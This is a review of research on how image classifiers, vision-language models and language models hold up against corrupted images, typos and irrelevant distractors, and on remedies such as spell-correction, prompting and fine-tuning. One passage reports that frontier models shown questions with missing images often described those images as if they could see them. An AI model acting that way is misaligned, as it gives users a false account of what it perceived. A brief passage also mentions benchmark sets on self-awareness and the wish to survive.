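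The same formula shows why a noise test cannot prove that a model is safe from attack. For the boundary to be at a distance of 1, the error rate at this noise level would have to fall to about one in 10²³, which is far too low for any test to measure.

The link suggests that defences against attacks should also help with noise, and some do. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had defeated still made a network's labels change 41% less often when images were altered slightly at random. But the theorem covers only noise added to pixel values. In 2021 tests by Geirhos and colleagues, the accuracy of networks trained to resist attacks fell by 50% when the picture was turned by 90 degrees.

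### Do gains on artificial corruptions carry over?

After ImageNet-C became the standard test, researchers began to ask whether a better score meant better performance on other photographs. Taori and colleagues, whose 204 classifiers appeared in the second section, found that models that were more accurate than expected on artificial corruptions generally had little or no such advantage on natural changes, such as newly collected photographs or unusual viewpoints. The main exceptions were some models trained on much larger datasets.

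Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that some gains carry over. They collected 1,000 naturally blurred photographs and found that methods that reduced errors on ImageNet-C's artificial blurs also reduced errors on these. Some methods also helped with ImageNet-R's paintings and sculptures. The two results are compatible because better handling of artificial blur can help with real blur without helping with an unusual viewpoint, which damages no detail.

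Another criticism is that methods can fit the benchmark even when their designers follow its rules. Many methods train a network on altered copies of its pictures. *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) measured how similar a network's representations of those alterations were to its representations of the test corruptions. The more similar they were, the better the network did on the corrupted pictures. Several methods helped much less on a new set of corruptions, which the researchers built to differ more from the usual training alterations.

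Hendrycks and Dietterich warned against training on their test corruptions but allowed other distortions, such as uniform noise, and it is hard to ban everything that resembles a test corruption. Training on similar corruptions is also less of a problem when the user knows which ones the model will meet. Someone installing a camera in a foggy harbour can train the model on fog, and a high fog score is then useful even if the model would fail on snow.

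ImageNet-C may understate how robust a model is when it meets the same corruption repeatedly. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), quoted in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), pointed out that the test gives a model no chance to adapt. When they let ResNet-50 recalculate its internal averages from unlabeled corrupted images, its mean corruption error fell from 76.7% to 62.2%.

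### Does ImageNet-C still separate models?

Training sets of billions of web pictures already include blur, grain and compression. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, a public collection of web images used for training. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model was trained on similar corruptions, which is not what the test's designers meant to measure.

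Li and colleagues built a replacement from six distortions that seldom occur on the web. They rebuilt pictures from tiles of other pictures (mosaic) or from short vertical strokes, shifted strips sideways (glitched), lightened and darkened alternate squares (checkerboard), or placed geometric shapes or small patches of other photographs (stickers) over the pictures. Nineteen people sorted the pictures into the same 16 categories as the models, making 11,400 judgments in total, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The table gives accuracy in per cent. EVA-G is the large vision transformer that scored highest.

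| | Mosaic | Strokes | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people. The averages support this, but they depend heavily on which distortions are tested. On the first three distortions, EVA-G averages 57.7%, close to the average person's 55.1% and below the best people's 64.0%. Its overall lead over the best people comes entirely from the other three. Each person also saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" row combines different people's top scores.

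Two of the distortions on which EVA-G leads, shapes and stickers, hide between 62% and 93% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models recognise these pictures partly from the visible background, for instance by answering "boat" when the background is water. That would be a different ability from recognising the object itself. Lighter covering reduces people's accuracy much less. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), 165 people scored 93.0% on intact pictures and 85% to 87% on partly covered ones.

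Models still make different mistakes from people. Their error consistency with people on LAION-C was at most about 0.45, similar to the range older models reached in 2021, even though accuracy had risen greatly.

ImageNet-C is still useful for ranking models. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, its rank correlation with LAION-C was 0.66 (Kendall's τ), which means that about 83% of all pairs of models were in the same order on both tests. Li and colleagues also report that scores vary far more on LAION-C, with a standard deviation of 27 points against about 10 on other tests. The 27 points probably include differences between mild and severe distortions, because the average scores of the 16 classifiers in their main results have a standard deviation of only about 17 points.

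Severe corruptions still separate mid-sized classifiers clearly. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) counts errors per category at severity 5. With Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 made 42.0 errors, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-V2 made 26.8, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 made 24.1. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per category, so if the count covers all of them, the error rates are 84%, 54% and 48%. With changed contrast, ViT-B/16 made more errors than ResNet-50, 24.1 against 21.2. Saxena and colleagues reused many of these corruption types in their tests of vision-language models.

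## Which image distortions do vision-language models fail on?

A classifier only has to name the main object in a photograph. A vision-language model may have to read a label, compare two bars in a chart or say which cup is on the left, so it can fail even when the main object is easy to recognise.

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. They used 49 distortions, 42 at three strengths and seven, such as mirroring, in a single form, for a total of 133 settings. In each setting, the models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly ask what a picture shows, and 532 ten-option exam questions from MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 subjects. The main results cover the nine models that answered directly with a letter. The other two are reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL.

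Most settings did little harm. On MMBench, about 80% of the mild ones lowered a model's accuracy by one point or less. The table shows some exceptions, along with strong darkening for comparison. The figures are accuracy drops on MMBench averaged across the nine models, some calculated from the published results for each model or family.

| Distortion | Setting | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | Enlarged 6 times | 30.7 |
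| Elastic distortion (stretching small regions) | Strongest | 25.3 |
| Zoom blur | Strongest | 11.7 |
| Vertical flip | Single form | 10.3 |
| Colour inversion | Single form | 10.1 |
| Glass blur | Mildest | 8.1 |
| Downsampling | Shrunk to 15% | 7.4 |
| Horizontal flip | Single form | 6.9 |
| Glass blur | Strongest | 5.7 |
| Darkening | Brightness cut to a tenth | 1.6 |

Strong upsampling caused the largest single drop, 33.9 points for Molmo2-8B. A vertical flip, which mirrors the picture from top to bottom, lowered scores more on average than 39 of the 42 graded distortions at full strength.

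These drops are too large to be due to chance, but many smaller ones could be. For one model at medium distortion strength, the 95% interval around a typical drop is about ±1.5 points on MMBench and ±2 points on MMMU-Pro.

### Why a bad-looking picture can be easy

Saxena and colleagues conclude that how damaged a picture looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. For example, if brightness falls to a tenth, pixels with values of 200 and 100 become 20 and 10. The picture looks almost black, but its edges have not moved and the first pixel is still twice as bright as the second. Glass blur, by contrast, swaps neighbouring pixels, which can break up small letters and thin lines even when the picture looks only slightly frosted.

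Some of the mismatch comes from the severity labels. For glass blur, Saxena and colleagues list only the width of the blur, so the amount of pixel swapping is probably the same at all three strengths. A wider blur would then smooth over the scrambled pixels, so the mildest setting may have damaged fine detail the most. This could explain why the Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the mildest setting, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the strongest.

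Solarizing, which lowered scores by 5.6 points at its mildest setting, is another doubtful case, because few people would call that setting's effect on printed text mild. It inverts every pixel brighter than a threshold of 200, so white paper, at 255, turns black. Black print stays black, so text on a white page would almost disappear.

Saxena and colleagues also found that harm did not rise steadily with a distortion's strength in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Many of these cases are probably due to chance, because the differences in results between strengths were often smaller than the sampling error.

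Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, provide better evidence because they matched the distortions for visible strength. They measured strength with LPIPS, a score fitted to human judgments of how different two images look. Six models answered 100 questions that required reading text in a picture. At the same four LPIPS distances, glass blur lowered the models' scores by an average of 45% relative to clean images, motion blur by 29%, Gaussian noise by 12%, lower contrast by 4% and frost by 2%.

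A person would probably also find text harder to read through glass blur than through frost. A general measure of visual difference does not reflect which details a question depends on. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) similarly found that, across 78 image corruptions, a question such as "what colour is the cup left of the chair?" was more sensitive to corruption than "is there a cup?"

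### Patches, resizing or orientation?

Saxena and colleagues suggest that glass blur and elastic distortion do so much harm because they disturb a model's image patches, but their results offer only limited support for this. Rotating or shearing a picture also moves outlines across patch borders, yet neither was among the five most harmful strong distortions for any of the nine models on MMBench, so a 30-degree rotation lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's score by at most 5.7 points. Glass blur also gave ResNet-50, which does not use patches, a higher error rate than the other ImageNet-C corruptions listed in the previous section. Loss of fine detail would explain both results without any special role for patches.

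The paper's second suggestion is that resizing harms the models through interpolation, the filling in of missing pixels. But shrinking a picture to 15% of its size lowered scores by only 7 points, while enlarging it six times lowered them by 31, even though shrinking destroys far more detail. If the model simply shrank the enlarged picture back to its usual input size, most of the content would survive.

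Cropping might explain the difference. If the software kept only the part of the enlarged picture that fits the original frame, the model would receive 44%, 11% and 3% of the picture at 1.5, 3 and 6 times the original width and height. The average drops at these settings were 3, 16 and 31 points. This is a guess, because Saxena and colleagues give only the scale factors and do not mention cropping. If it is right, the test measures the effect of missing content rather than interpolation.

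Their general conclusion that the models are "spatially fragile" depends heavily on two of the 49 distortions. They count 58 cases on MMBench in which a model lost more than ten points, and attribute about two-thirds of them to spatial or resampling distortions. Medium and strong upsampling and strong elastic distortion account for 27 of the 58.

The third suggestion is that the models have learned which way up things usually are. A vertical flip is a poor test of this because it also makes text hard to read and, like the mirroring in the first section, can change the right answer. A horizontal flip has the same problems but leaves people and trees upright. The vertical flip lowered scores by 3.4 points more than the horizontal flip, which gives a rough idea of how much upside-down objects add to the drop. Separately scoring the questions that don't involve text or directions would give a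 better estimate.

Colour inversion, which can also change the right answer, cost 10.1 points on MMBench but only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro.

### Larger, smaller and compressed models

The next table gives each model's clean accuracy, its accuracy without images, and its average drop over all 133 settings. Saxena and colleagues report the average drop as a share of visual gain, which is the number of points a model gains when given the images. The table converts this share back to points.

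| Model | MMBench: clean | No image | Drop | MMMU-Pro: clean | No image | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 40.2 | 1.9 | 31.5 | 24.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 42.0 | 2.5 | 35.2 | 23.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 43.0 | 1.7 | 40.7 | 23.7 | 2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 41.4 | 3.5 | 37.3 | 25.0 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 38.3 | 3.3 | 41.0 | 26.8 | 2.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 42.1 | 2.7 | 42.0 | 26.9 | 0.8 |
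| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 44.9 | 2.4 | 31.8 | 19.8 | 0.6 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 40.0 | 2.1 | 31.2 | 23.8 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 41.2 | 2.8 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 2.6 |

On MMBench, the largest model in each family with several sizes had the smallest drop in score, but the differences between families were bigger than those between sizes. Qwen3-VL-4B's score dropped less than that of InternVL3.5-14B, which has more than three times as many parameters. Families also had different weaknesses. Strong shot noise, the grain that comes from too little light reaching a sensor, lowered scores by 12.9 points for Gemma and 12.4 for the InternVL models, but only 5.1 for the Qwen models.

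On MMMU-Pro, image distortions lowered the scores of larger Qwen models more. Seeing the images raised the 30B model's score by 17 points and the 4B model's by only 7, so the 30B model had a larger gain to lose.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) tested two models small enough for phones and robots. One was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, and the other was SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters. Erol moderately blurred 100 images that both models had handled correctly. Each model then got three wrong, a 3-point drop in accuracy with an interval of 0 to 7 points.

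Erol's experiment gives no good evidence that compression makes a model more sensitive to blur, although Erol infers that it does. The compressed model fell from 100 to 97 on the blurred images, while the uncompressed 7B model scored 97 both before and after the blur. But Erol had selected images that the compressed model got right, so its score could only fall. A 3B version fell from 81 to 77, which is too small a change to settle the effect of size.

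### Answering without looking at the picture

A model that doesn't use the image gives the same answers however distorted the image is, so its accuracy doesn't drop. This is a serious problem for noise tests, because even without images the nine models kept on average 47% of their clean score on MMBench and 67% on MMMU-Pro. Guessing explains only part of this, since guessing among ten options would give about 10% on MMMU-Pro, and the models scored 20% to 27% without images.

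Qwen3-VL-4B scored half a point higher on average on MMMU-Pro with distorted pictures than with clean ones, and it beat its clean score in 74% of the 133 settings. This improvement is probably luck. Half a point is fewer than three of the 532 questions, and every setting is compared with the same clean run. If the model happened to miss a few borderline questions in that run, most of the settings would look better. Saxena and colleagues take the improvement as confirmation that the model hardly uses the pictures, which its small visual gain does suggest.

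They also call two distortions "truly adversarial" because this model scored lower with them than with no image. The difference was 0.3 points, which amounts to one or two questions.

Much larger commercial models also score well without images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions from six test sets, including MMMU-Pro, with the images missing. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal scores, and they often described the missing images as if they could see them. GPT-5.1 did noticeably worse when it was told there was no image and asked to guess, so a no-image score also depends on the wording of the prompt.

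Asadi and colleagues then trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of a chest X-ray test set, without the X-rays. On the held-out questions, it beat all the vision-language models they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had presumably learned patterns in how people wrote the test's questions and wrong options. Blurring the X-rays would not change this model's answers, since it never receives the images, so it would appear perfectly robust in a blur test.

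### Scientific images

In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested seven models on chemistry and mathematics questions with pictures. They blurred, faded, rotated and cropped each picture at four strengths. In a separate test, they removed increasing amounts of the picture from one side. The table gives results, in per cent, for six of the models on chemistry questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

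| Model | Clean | Distorted | Part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 80.3 | 70.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1 | 84.0 | 42.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5 | 43.6 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0 | 53.5 | 18.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 39.4 | 39.4 | 46.9 |

Rehman and Shafique conclude that clean accuracy does not reliably predict robustness. Some of these results suggest problems with the test, though the conclusion may still be true. Claude Opus 4.7 scored ten points higher when part of the picture was missing than when the picture was complete. On a harder set of chemistry exam questions, it got none right, although random guessing would usually get some. Rehman and Shafique got the same result when they repeated the run, but they used the same prompts and the same program for reading answers, so any fault in those would have recurred.

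The test sets were also very small. The reported percentages are consistent with about 94 ScienceQA questions and 46 exam questions. Gemini's clean score of 58.00% is impossible with 94 questions, so Gemini probably answered a different set of questions.

LLaVA-NeXT's average score did not change under distortion, either here or on the mathematics questions, as one would expect from a model that hardly uses the pictures. The most credible finding is that GPT-4.1 and the two open models at the top of the table lost only 1 to 5 points to these distortions.

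### Documents, charts and photographed pages

After their pilot, Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 812 questions about pictures containing text. They applied glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, colour shift and snow, each at three strengths. In the worst setting, models kept on average 83% of their undistorted-image score on documents, receipts, street signs and similar material, but only 68% on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Commercial models tended to be the most robust. Cheng and colleagues chose distortions that lowered scores substantially and showed clear differences between models, so everyday image damage may lower scores less.

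Image corruption can be especially harmful on chart questions, where one misread figure can spoil the whole calculation. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) averaged results over 20 ordinary corruptions and found that Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 79.9% to 54.0% on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, but only from 56.6% to 55.4% on MMMU, from which MMMU-Pro was derived. One of the 20 corruptions was a blank image, which lowers the average on ChartQA but does less harm on questions that a model can answer from the text.

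Tests with simulated damage may understate how much models' scores drop on real page captures. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares 58 models on converting page images into structured text. Each of its 1,475 pages comes in a clean version, a version with simulated damage and a real capture that someone had photographed or shared. Scores fell by an average of 3.3 points with simulated damage and 11.6 on the real captures. The best model differed between versions, and Gemini 3.6 Flash led on the real captures. A developer who tested only with simulated damage would have expected less than a third of the real loss, though the simulated damage may have been too light.

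*Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) also used physically recaptured documents to test problems such as curved pages, uneven lighting and photographs of screens. It concluded that parameter count alone does not determine how robust a model is to these problems.

### Misspellings and image noise

Users can send a mistyped question with a grainy picture, so a few researchers have tested both kinds of noise. *Multimodal Large Language Model (MLLM) Noise Resistance* (2025) added misspellings to 10 text prompts and random pixel noise to 30 image prompts. It concludes that LLaVA and GPT-4o were less resistant to noise than GPT-3.5, an older text-only model. The comparison is weak because there were so few prompts that one changed answer moves the text score by ten points.

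*Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) covers 11 types of noise in medical images and questions, and shows that leading models do worse with either typing errors or artefacts in CT scans. Researchers would need to score the same items with each kind of noise alone and with both together to find out whether the two kinds make each other's effects worse.

### Does reasoning mode help with pictures?

Saxena and colleagues compared three ways of using two Qwen3-VL models: answering directly, answering after a prompt to think step by step, and switching to a separate version trained for long reasoning. The scores on distorted images are averages over the 133 settings.

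| Model | Method | MMBench: clean → distorted | MMMU-Pro: clean → distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Direct | 88.4 → 86.5 | 31.5 → 32.0 |
| 4B | Step-by-step prompt | 86.9 → 84.4 | 32.1 → 30.8 |
| 4B | Reasoning version | 89.3 → 87.5 | 43.5 → 41.0 |
| 8B | Direct | 90.2 → 87.7 | 35.2 → 34.7 |
| 8B | Step-by-step prompt | 89.6 → 86.4 | 42.0 → 38.9 |
| 8B | Reasoning version | 91.1 → 88.1 | 50.0 → 46.2 |

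On the exam questions, distortion lowered the reasoning versions' scores more than the direct versions', but the reasoning versions still scored 9 to 12 points higher on distorted pictures. On MMBench, where the main difficulty is seeing what is in the picture, they scored at most one point higher.

The reasoning version's advantage almost disappeared when the image became nearly useless. On MMMU-Pro, the 8B reasoning version fell 23 points to 27% in its worst setting, while the direct version fell 9 points to 26% in its worst setting. Both scores were close to the 24% that the direct version got with no image.

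Results on charts are similar. In tests by Sun and colleagues, reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on clean ChartQA images from 79.9% to 86.6%, but on corrupted images the two versions scored almost the same, 54.0% and 54.3%. *CLEAR* (2026), a paper on a training method, reports that written reasoning made almost no difference on heavily degraded images, averaging 60.0% against the base model's 60.2%. Reasoning helps a model use the details it can make out, but can't recover details, such as a number on a chart, that blur has removed.

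Reasoning may make a model more vulnerable to misleading details added to an image. Sun and colleagues built Distract-Bench by adding true but irrelevant details to 506 pictures from mathematics and exam questions. One question asks which group of kittens matches a description, and the added label "Five Cats" marks a wrong group that does contain five. GPT-5.5 designed most of the additions, an image generator drew them, and people checked every picture.

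| Model | Clean | With distractor | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning versions of it (average) | 79.2 | 68.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| Its reasoning version | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 |

All six reasoning versions lost more than the models they came from. Under ordinary corruptions of the same 506 pictures, the reasoning versions kept a slightly larger share of their scores on the clean pictures, on average, than the original models did, so they are probably not more fragile in general. The evidence is limited because five of the six share one original model and the difference for Qwen3-VL-8B is about 14 questions.

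GPT-5 mentioned the added detail in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones, which suggests that it often used the detail in its reasoning. But the instructions for drawing the additions specified bright red by default, and a person seeing a red label on an exam diagram might reasonably take it for a hint. As with the arithmetic distractors described earlier, human scores on the altered pictures would help show how many of these errors are failures to ignore irrelevant material.

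## What makes models more robust to noise?

A developer can correct an input before the model reads it, add advice to the prompt, or train the model to handle noise. Many of these remedies also raise scores on clean inputs, so a higher score on noisy inputs shows greater robustness only if the drop in accuracy from clean to noisy inputs has also shrunk.

### Correcting the text first

Spelling correction and similar clean-up are still the main defences in commercial systems, according to Tao and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues tested three defences on Llama-3.1-8B: a spell-checker, a prompt that took the noise into account, and self-repair, in which the model rewrites the question before answering it. They used 100 questions each from BoolQ and GSM8K, with typos in one word out of ten. In a separate run, the larger Llama-3.3-70B did the rewriting. The table shows the change in accuracy in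 points, converted from the published percentages.

| | BoolQ, wrong keys | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, wrong keys | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to typos | −10 | −10 | −16 | −14 |
| Effect of spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Effect of noise-aware prompt | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Effect of self-repair | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Lost to typos, separate run | −7 | −8 | −21 | −20 |
| Effect of rewriting by 70B model | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

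No method consistently recovered the lost accuracy. Each percentage point is one question, so all of the spell-checker's effects could be chance. The drop under self-repair on BoolQ with wrong keys, from 73% to 13%, is far too large to be chance. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the model rewriting parts of the passage that the question depended on. But guessing yes or no would score about 50%, so many replies probably contained no usable answer.

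Zhu and colleagues say these remedies failed because noise damages both tokens and attention, as described earlier, and each remedy repairs only one of them. This may explain why their interventions inside the model failed, but it doesn't fit spelling correction. A correctly restored word produces its original tokens, so neither kind of damage remains. When Zhu and colleagues put back the exact tokens of every damaged word, all four models returned to their clean scores, which was inevitable because the input was clean again. The text-based remedies more likely failed because their corrections were incomplete or wrong.

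Zhu and colleagues also built a corrector that uses only the noisy text. It flags words that are rare, surprising or split into many tokens, and replaces them with similarly spelled words from its vocabulary. It found misspelled words fairly reliably, but restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time. At this noise rate, a 50-word problem has five typos, so if each has a 68% chance of being repaired correctly, only 15% of such problems would be fully corrected. The corrector did not harm clean inputs, but across eight combinations of model and test set, it produced no statistically clear gains and one clear loss.

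A wrong correction can be worse than the typo because it replaces a visible error with a dictionary word that reads normally. Mistyped numbers are even harder to detect, for the reasons given earlier.

Rewriting also had erratic effects on code generation. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-480B clean up task descriptions for three much smaller models. Across nine combinations of model and test set, this raised scores on mistyped descriptions by an average of 0.8 points but lowered scores on reworded ones by an average of 12.6. A reworded description contains few errors to fix, and a rewrite can lose details. One score fell from 46.6% to 0.2%, which suggests that the rewrites left out something required by the automatic check, such as the function's name.

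Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) had earlier run into the same difficulty in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*. They tried to remove typing, grammar, scanning and speech-recognition errors, as well as distracting content, before a model answered, and found this hard, particularly with open-weight models.

### Refining a problem before solving it

In *GSM-Noise*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a broader kind of rewriting on noisy school arithmetic problems. The model filters out irrelevant details and restructures the key points before reasoning. Asking for this step in the prompt improved results by 2% to 12%, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) by 4% to 13%, and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good outputs) by 3% to 25%.

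*R³ Prompting* (2023) used a similar idea. The model first picks out the key sentences of a problem, then rephrases the problem, then solves it. The worked examples in the prompt include irrelevant sentences, some on topic ("Josh had 7 marbles in his collection") and some off topic (Josh's father's working hours).

Zhang and colleagues describe refinement as lowering the entropy, or uncertainty, of the input. Rewriting can remove a distractor before the arithmetic begins, or put a garbled sentence into words that the model handles better, but it can't recover a fact that neither the noisy text nor the model's general knowledge contains. The results also conflict less with those of Zhu and colleagues than they seem to, since self-repair gained 8 points on GSM8K problems with wrong-key typos. A short arithmetic problem is easier to rewrite without losing information than a BoolQ passage.

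### Telling the model to ignore distractors

Adding one sentence of advice to a prompt takes almost no effort. Luo and colleagues tried four prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, using the AntIF arithmetic problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt | Clean | Same-type thing | Look-alike name | False rumour | Irrelevant numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 76.2 | 65.3 | 70.6 | 68.1 | 47.6 |
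| Ignore irrelevant information | 77.8 | 65.7 | 71.8 | 69.4 | 48.4 |
| Work step by step | 78.6 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 45.2 |
| Solve easier sub-problems first | 79.8 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 67.3 | 45.2 |
| Use earlier answers as hints | 79.0 | 66.1 | 69.8 | 67.7 | 43.1 |

Luo and colleagues recommend telling models to ignore irrelevant information, because only that prompt raised every score. On a test of about 248 questions, it added just one to three correct answers for each kind of distractor and four on clean problems. Because scores rose more on clean problems, the accuracy drop from irrelevant numbers grew slightly, from 28.6 to 29.4 points.

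All three prompts that encourage longer working lowered accuracy when the problem contained irrelevant numbers. Luo and colleagues think these prompts made the model overanalyse the problem. Working step by step lowered the score by only six questions, so this is weak evidence. Solving sub-problems first averaged 63.6% over the four distractors, about the same as the 63.8% for advice to ignore irrelevant numbers.

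Lee and colleagues also found only limited gains on NoisyBench from three automatic prompting methods that revise the prompt, keep notes or organise the context. These methods themselves rely on language models, and they sometimes removed information that the task needed.

### Fine-tuning on noisy examples

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on problems with distractors using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy under interference rose by an average of 17% across GSM8K, HotpotQA and BoolQ.

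Clean accuracy stayed about the same on GSM8K and rose by 8% to 9% on the other two sets. Part of the improvement on those two probably came from practice with the type of question. Fine-tuning a second copy on the same questions without distractors would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of training with distractors. Luo and colleagues chose Mistral-7B because it had the lowest clean score, so it had more room to improve than a stronger model.

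Typos in training examples do little harm if the answers are right. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained three older models on sentiment, question answering and translation, with noise in 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples. The largest loss from typos was 2.0 points, and several scores rose slightly. Wrong answers did far more damage. Reversing 40% of the sentiment labels lowered Qwen2-0.5B's score from 94.4% to 57.7%.

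Tao and colleagues tested whether training on noisy text makes models more robust by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again with LoRA, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy improved by 5%, 6% and 19% at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and accuracy on clean text did not change. If these rates refer to random character errors, the 19% gain at the 30% rate is for almost unreadable text, since only 6% of eight-letter words would stay intact (0.7⁸). The 5% gain at the 10% rate is a better guide to ordinary typing.

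Zhu and colleagues recommend training models to represent text more robustly, although they did not test this. One existing method is BPE-dropout, which Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita proposed in 2020. It skips some of the tokenizer's merges at random during training, so the model sees the same word split in many ways. This should help with unfamiliar splits, but not with lost letters or altered numbers.

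### Rewarding a model for finding the right passage

Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning often made models worse. They built a training set, NoisyInstruct, whose questions come with distractors, helpful hints, both or neither. Besides ordinary fine-tuning, they tried reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

The paper's own method, RARE, adds another reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of the model's reasoning. A second model checks this text against the correct source. This helps distinguish a model that used the right passage from one that guessed or already knew the answer.

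As in the earlier NoisyBench table, the scores below are ordinary means over the 11 test sets, not the published harmonic means.

| Model | Distractor | Before training | Fine-tuning | Answer reward | Answer reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random document | 46.6 | 31.9 | 47.7 | 51.0 |
| | Random chat | 43.0 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| | Tailored | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
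| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random document | 36.2 | 41.3 | 42.6 | 45.2 |
| | Random chat | 37.2 | 26.0 | 35.2 | 38.9 |
| | Tailored | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random document | 52.6 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 54.6 |
| | Random chat | 53.7 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| | Tailored | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

RARE gave the best average in every row, but its gains over the untrained model ranged from 1.7 to 15.7 points. The largest model gained only about two points with each kind of distractor. With tailored distractors, most of the smaller models' improvement came from the answer reward, and RARE added two or three points. Lee and colleagues report a gain of 55% for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is 44.7, not 55.5, which makes the gain 25%.

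Two tests also account for nearly half of the biggest gain, which the DeepSeek model made with tailored distractors. Its score rose from 51% to 88% on the questions about self-awareness and from 41% to 83% on those about the wish to survive. Lee and colleagues say that RARE also improves performance on clean inputs, so some of the gains in the table are not specific to noise.

They blame the damage from fine-tuning on catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases older abilities. Results on AIME mathematics problems, which contain everything needed to solve them, support this explanation. Fine-tuning cut Qwen3-30B's score on these problems from 60% to 38% when the input included a random document. Luo and colleagues avoided this damage partly because they trained and tested on the same sets of questions. NoisyInstruct covers general tasks, and its examples may have disrupted the long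 reasoning that these models had already learned.

### Training on the noisy questions themselves

Yang and colleagues tried to improve code models without any correct answers or clean examples. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, updates a model on the same noisy tasks that it has to solve:

1. The model corrects the task description. If the length changes by more than half, the program discards the correction and keeps the original.
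2. The model writes 64 programs from the corrected description. Software groups those with the same structure, ignoring the names of variables, and takes one from the largest group as the target.
3. The model writes 32 programs from the original noisy description. Each earns a reward for resembling the target, for containing usable code and for avoiding repetition.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards the programs with higher rewards.

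The model trains on the noisy description, paired with a target that comes from the corrected version. After training, it answers noisy requests without a correction step.

Training towards a model's most common program raised scores by an average of 3.7 points on mistyped descriptions, 3.5 on descriptions with odd synonyms and 3.4 on reworded ones, across three models and three test sets. On HumanEval with typos, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B rose from 53.0% to 55.5%, recovering less than a quarter of the 11 points it had lost to typos. The training could also raise scores on clean descriptions, so even this gain may not be entirely due to robustness. If most of the 64 programs share a mistake, the model learns it.

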